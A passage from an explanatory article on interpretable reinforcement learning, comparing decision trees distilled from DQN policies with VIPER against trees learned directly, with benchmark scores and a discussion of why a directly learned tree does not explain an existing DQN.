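| Pendulum | 16 leaves | −207.5 | Policy optimisation | −628.5 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 8 leaves | 0.19 | Optimal-tree search | 0.68 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 8 leaves | 0.80 | Optimal-tree search | 0.43 |
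| PrereqWorld | none (depth 5.7 against 4.3) | −4.00 | Iterative Bounding, DQN version | −4.08 |
| PotholeWorld | none (depth 6.0 against 5.4) | 46.3 | Iterative Bounding, DQN version | 46.9 |

Neither copying a DQN with VIPER nor learning a tree directly is always better. VIPER depends heavily on the quality of its teacher. In Cart Pole, the DQN averaged only 305.6, and the tree that copied it improved on that with 367.1. In Pendulum, the DQN scored −153.8, and copying it worked much better than learning a tree directly. The tic-tac-toe result mainly reflects the time limit, since the solver had not finished its search after two hours.

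The last two rows come from simple artificial tasks. In PrereqWorld, an agent makes items in the right order, and in PotholeWorld it changes lanes to avoid potholes. Topin and colleagues designed PotholeWorld so that pruning the best large tree would not give the best small one, which favours learning a tree directly. A tree with no tests that always drives in the safe lane earns 45 points in PotholeWorld, so the differences in reward are smaller than the averages may suggest.

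Silva and colleagues report a much larger advantage for direct learning in Cart Pole, with scores of 499.5 for their converted tree and 66.3 for a tree fitted to a network's recorded actions. But unlike VIPER's trees, the fitted tree had no corrections from its own play. Marton and colleagues' fitted trees averaged 476 in the same game, so the low score reflects that particular tree more than distillation in general.

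### A better controller may explain nothing about the DQN

For a new task, a small tree that plays well may be preferable to a DQN with a separate explanation. The tree is itself the policy, so it doesn't need to copy another one faithfully. But if a DQN is already in use, a tree learned directly from the game doesn't show how that DQN chooses its actions, because the tree was trained without the DQN's actions or Q-values. Even if the two earn the same reward, they may choose different moves and fail in different situations. Replacing the DQN with the tree would make future decisions easier to explain, but not those the DQN has already made.

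In Frozen Lake, the leaves that VIPER used on the right-hand side did not help its tree play, but they were the part of the tree that described what the teacher did there. The solver's tree played much better, partly because it did not need to describe the teacher.
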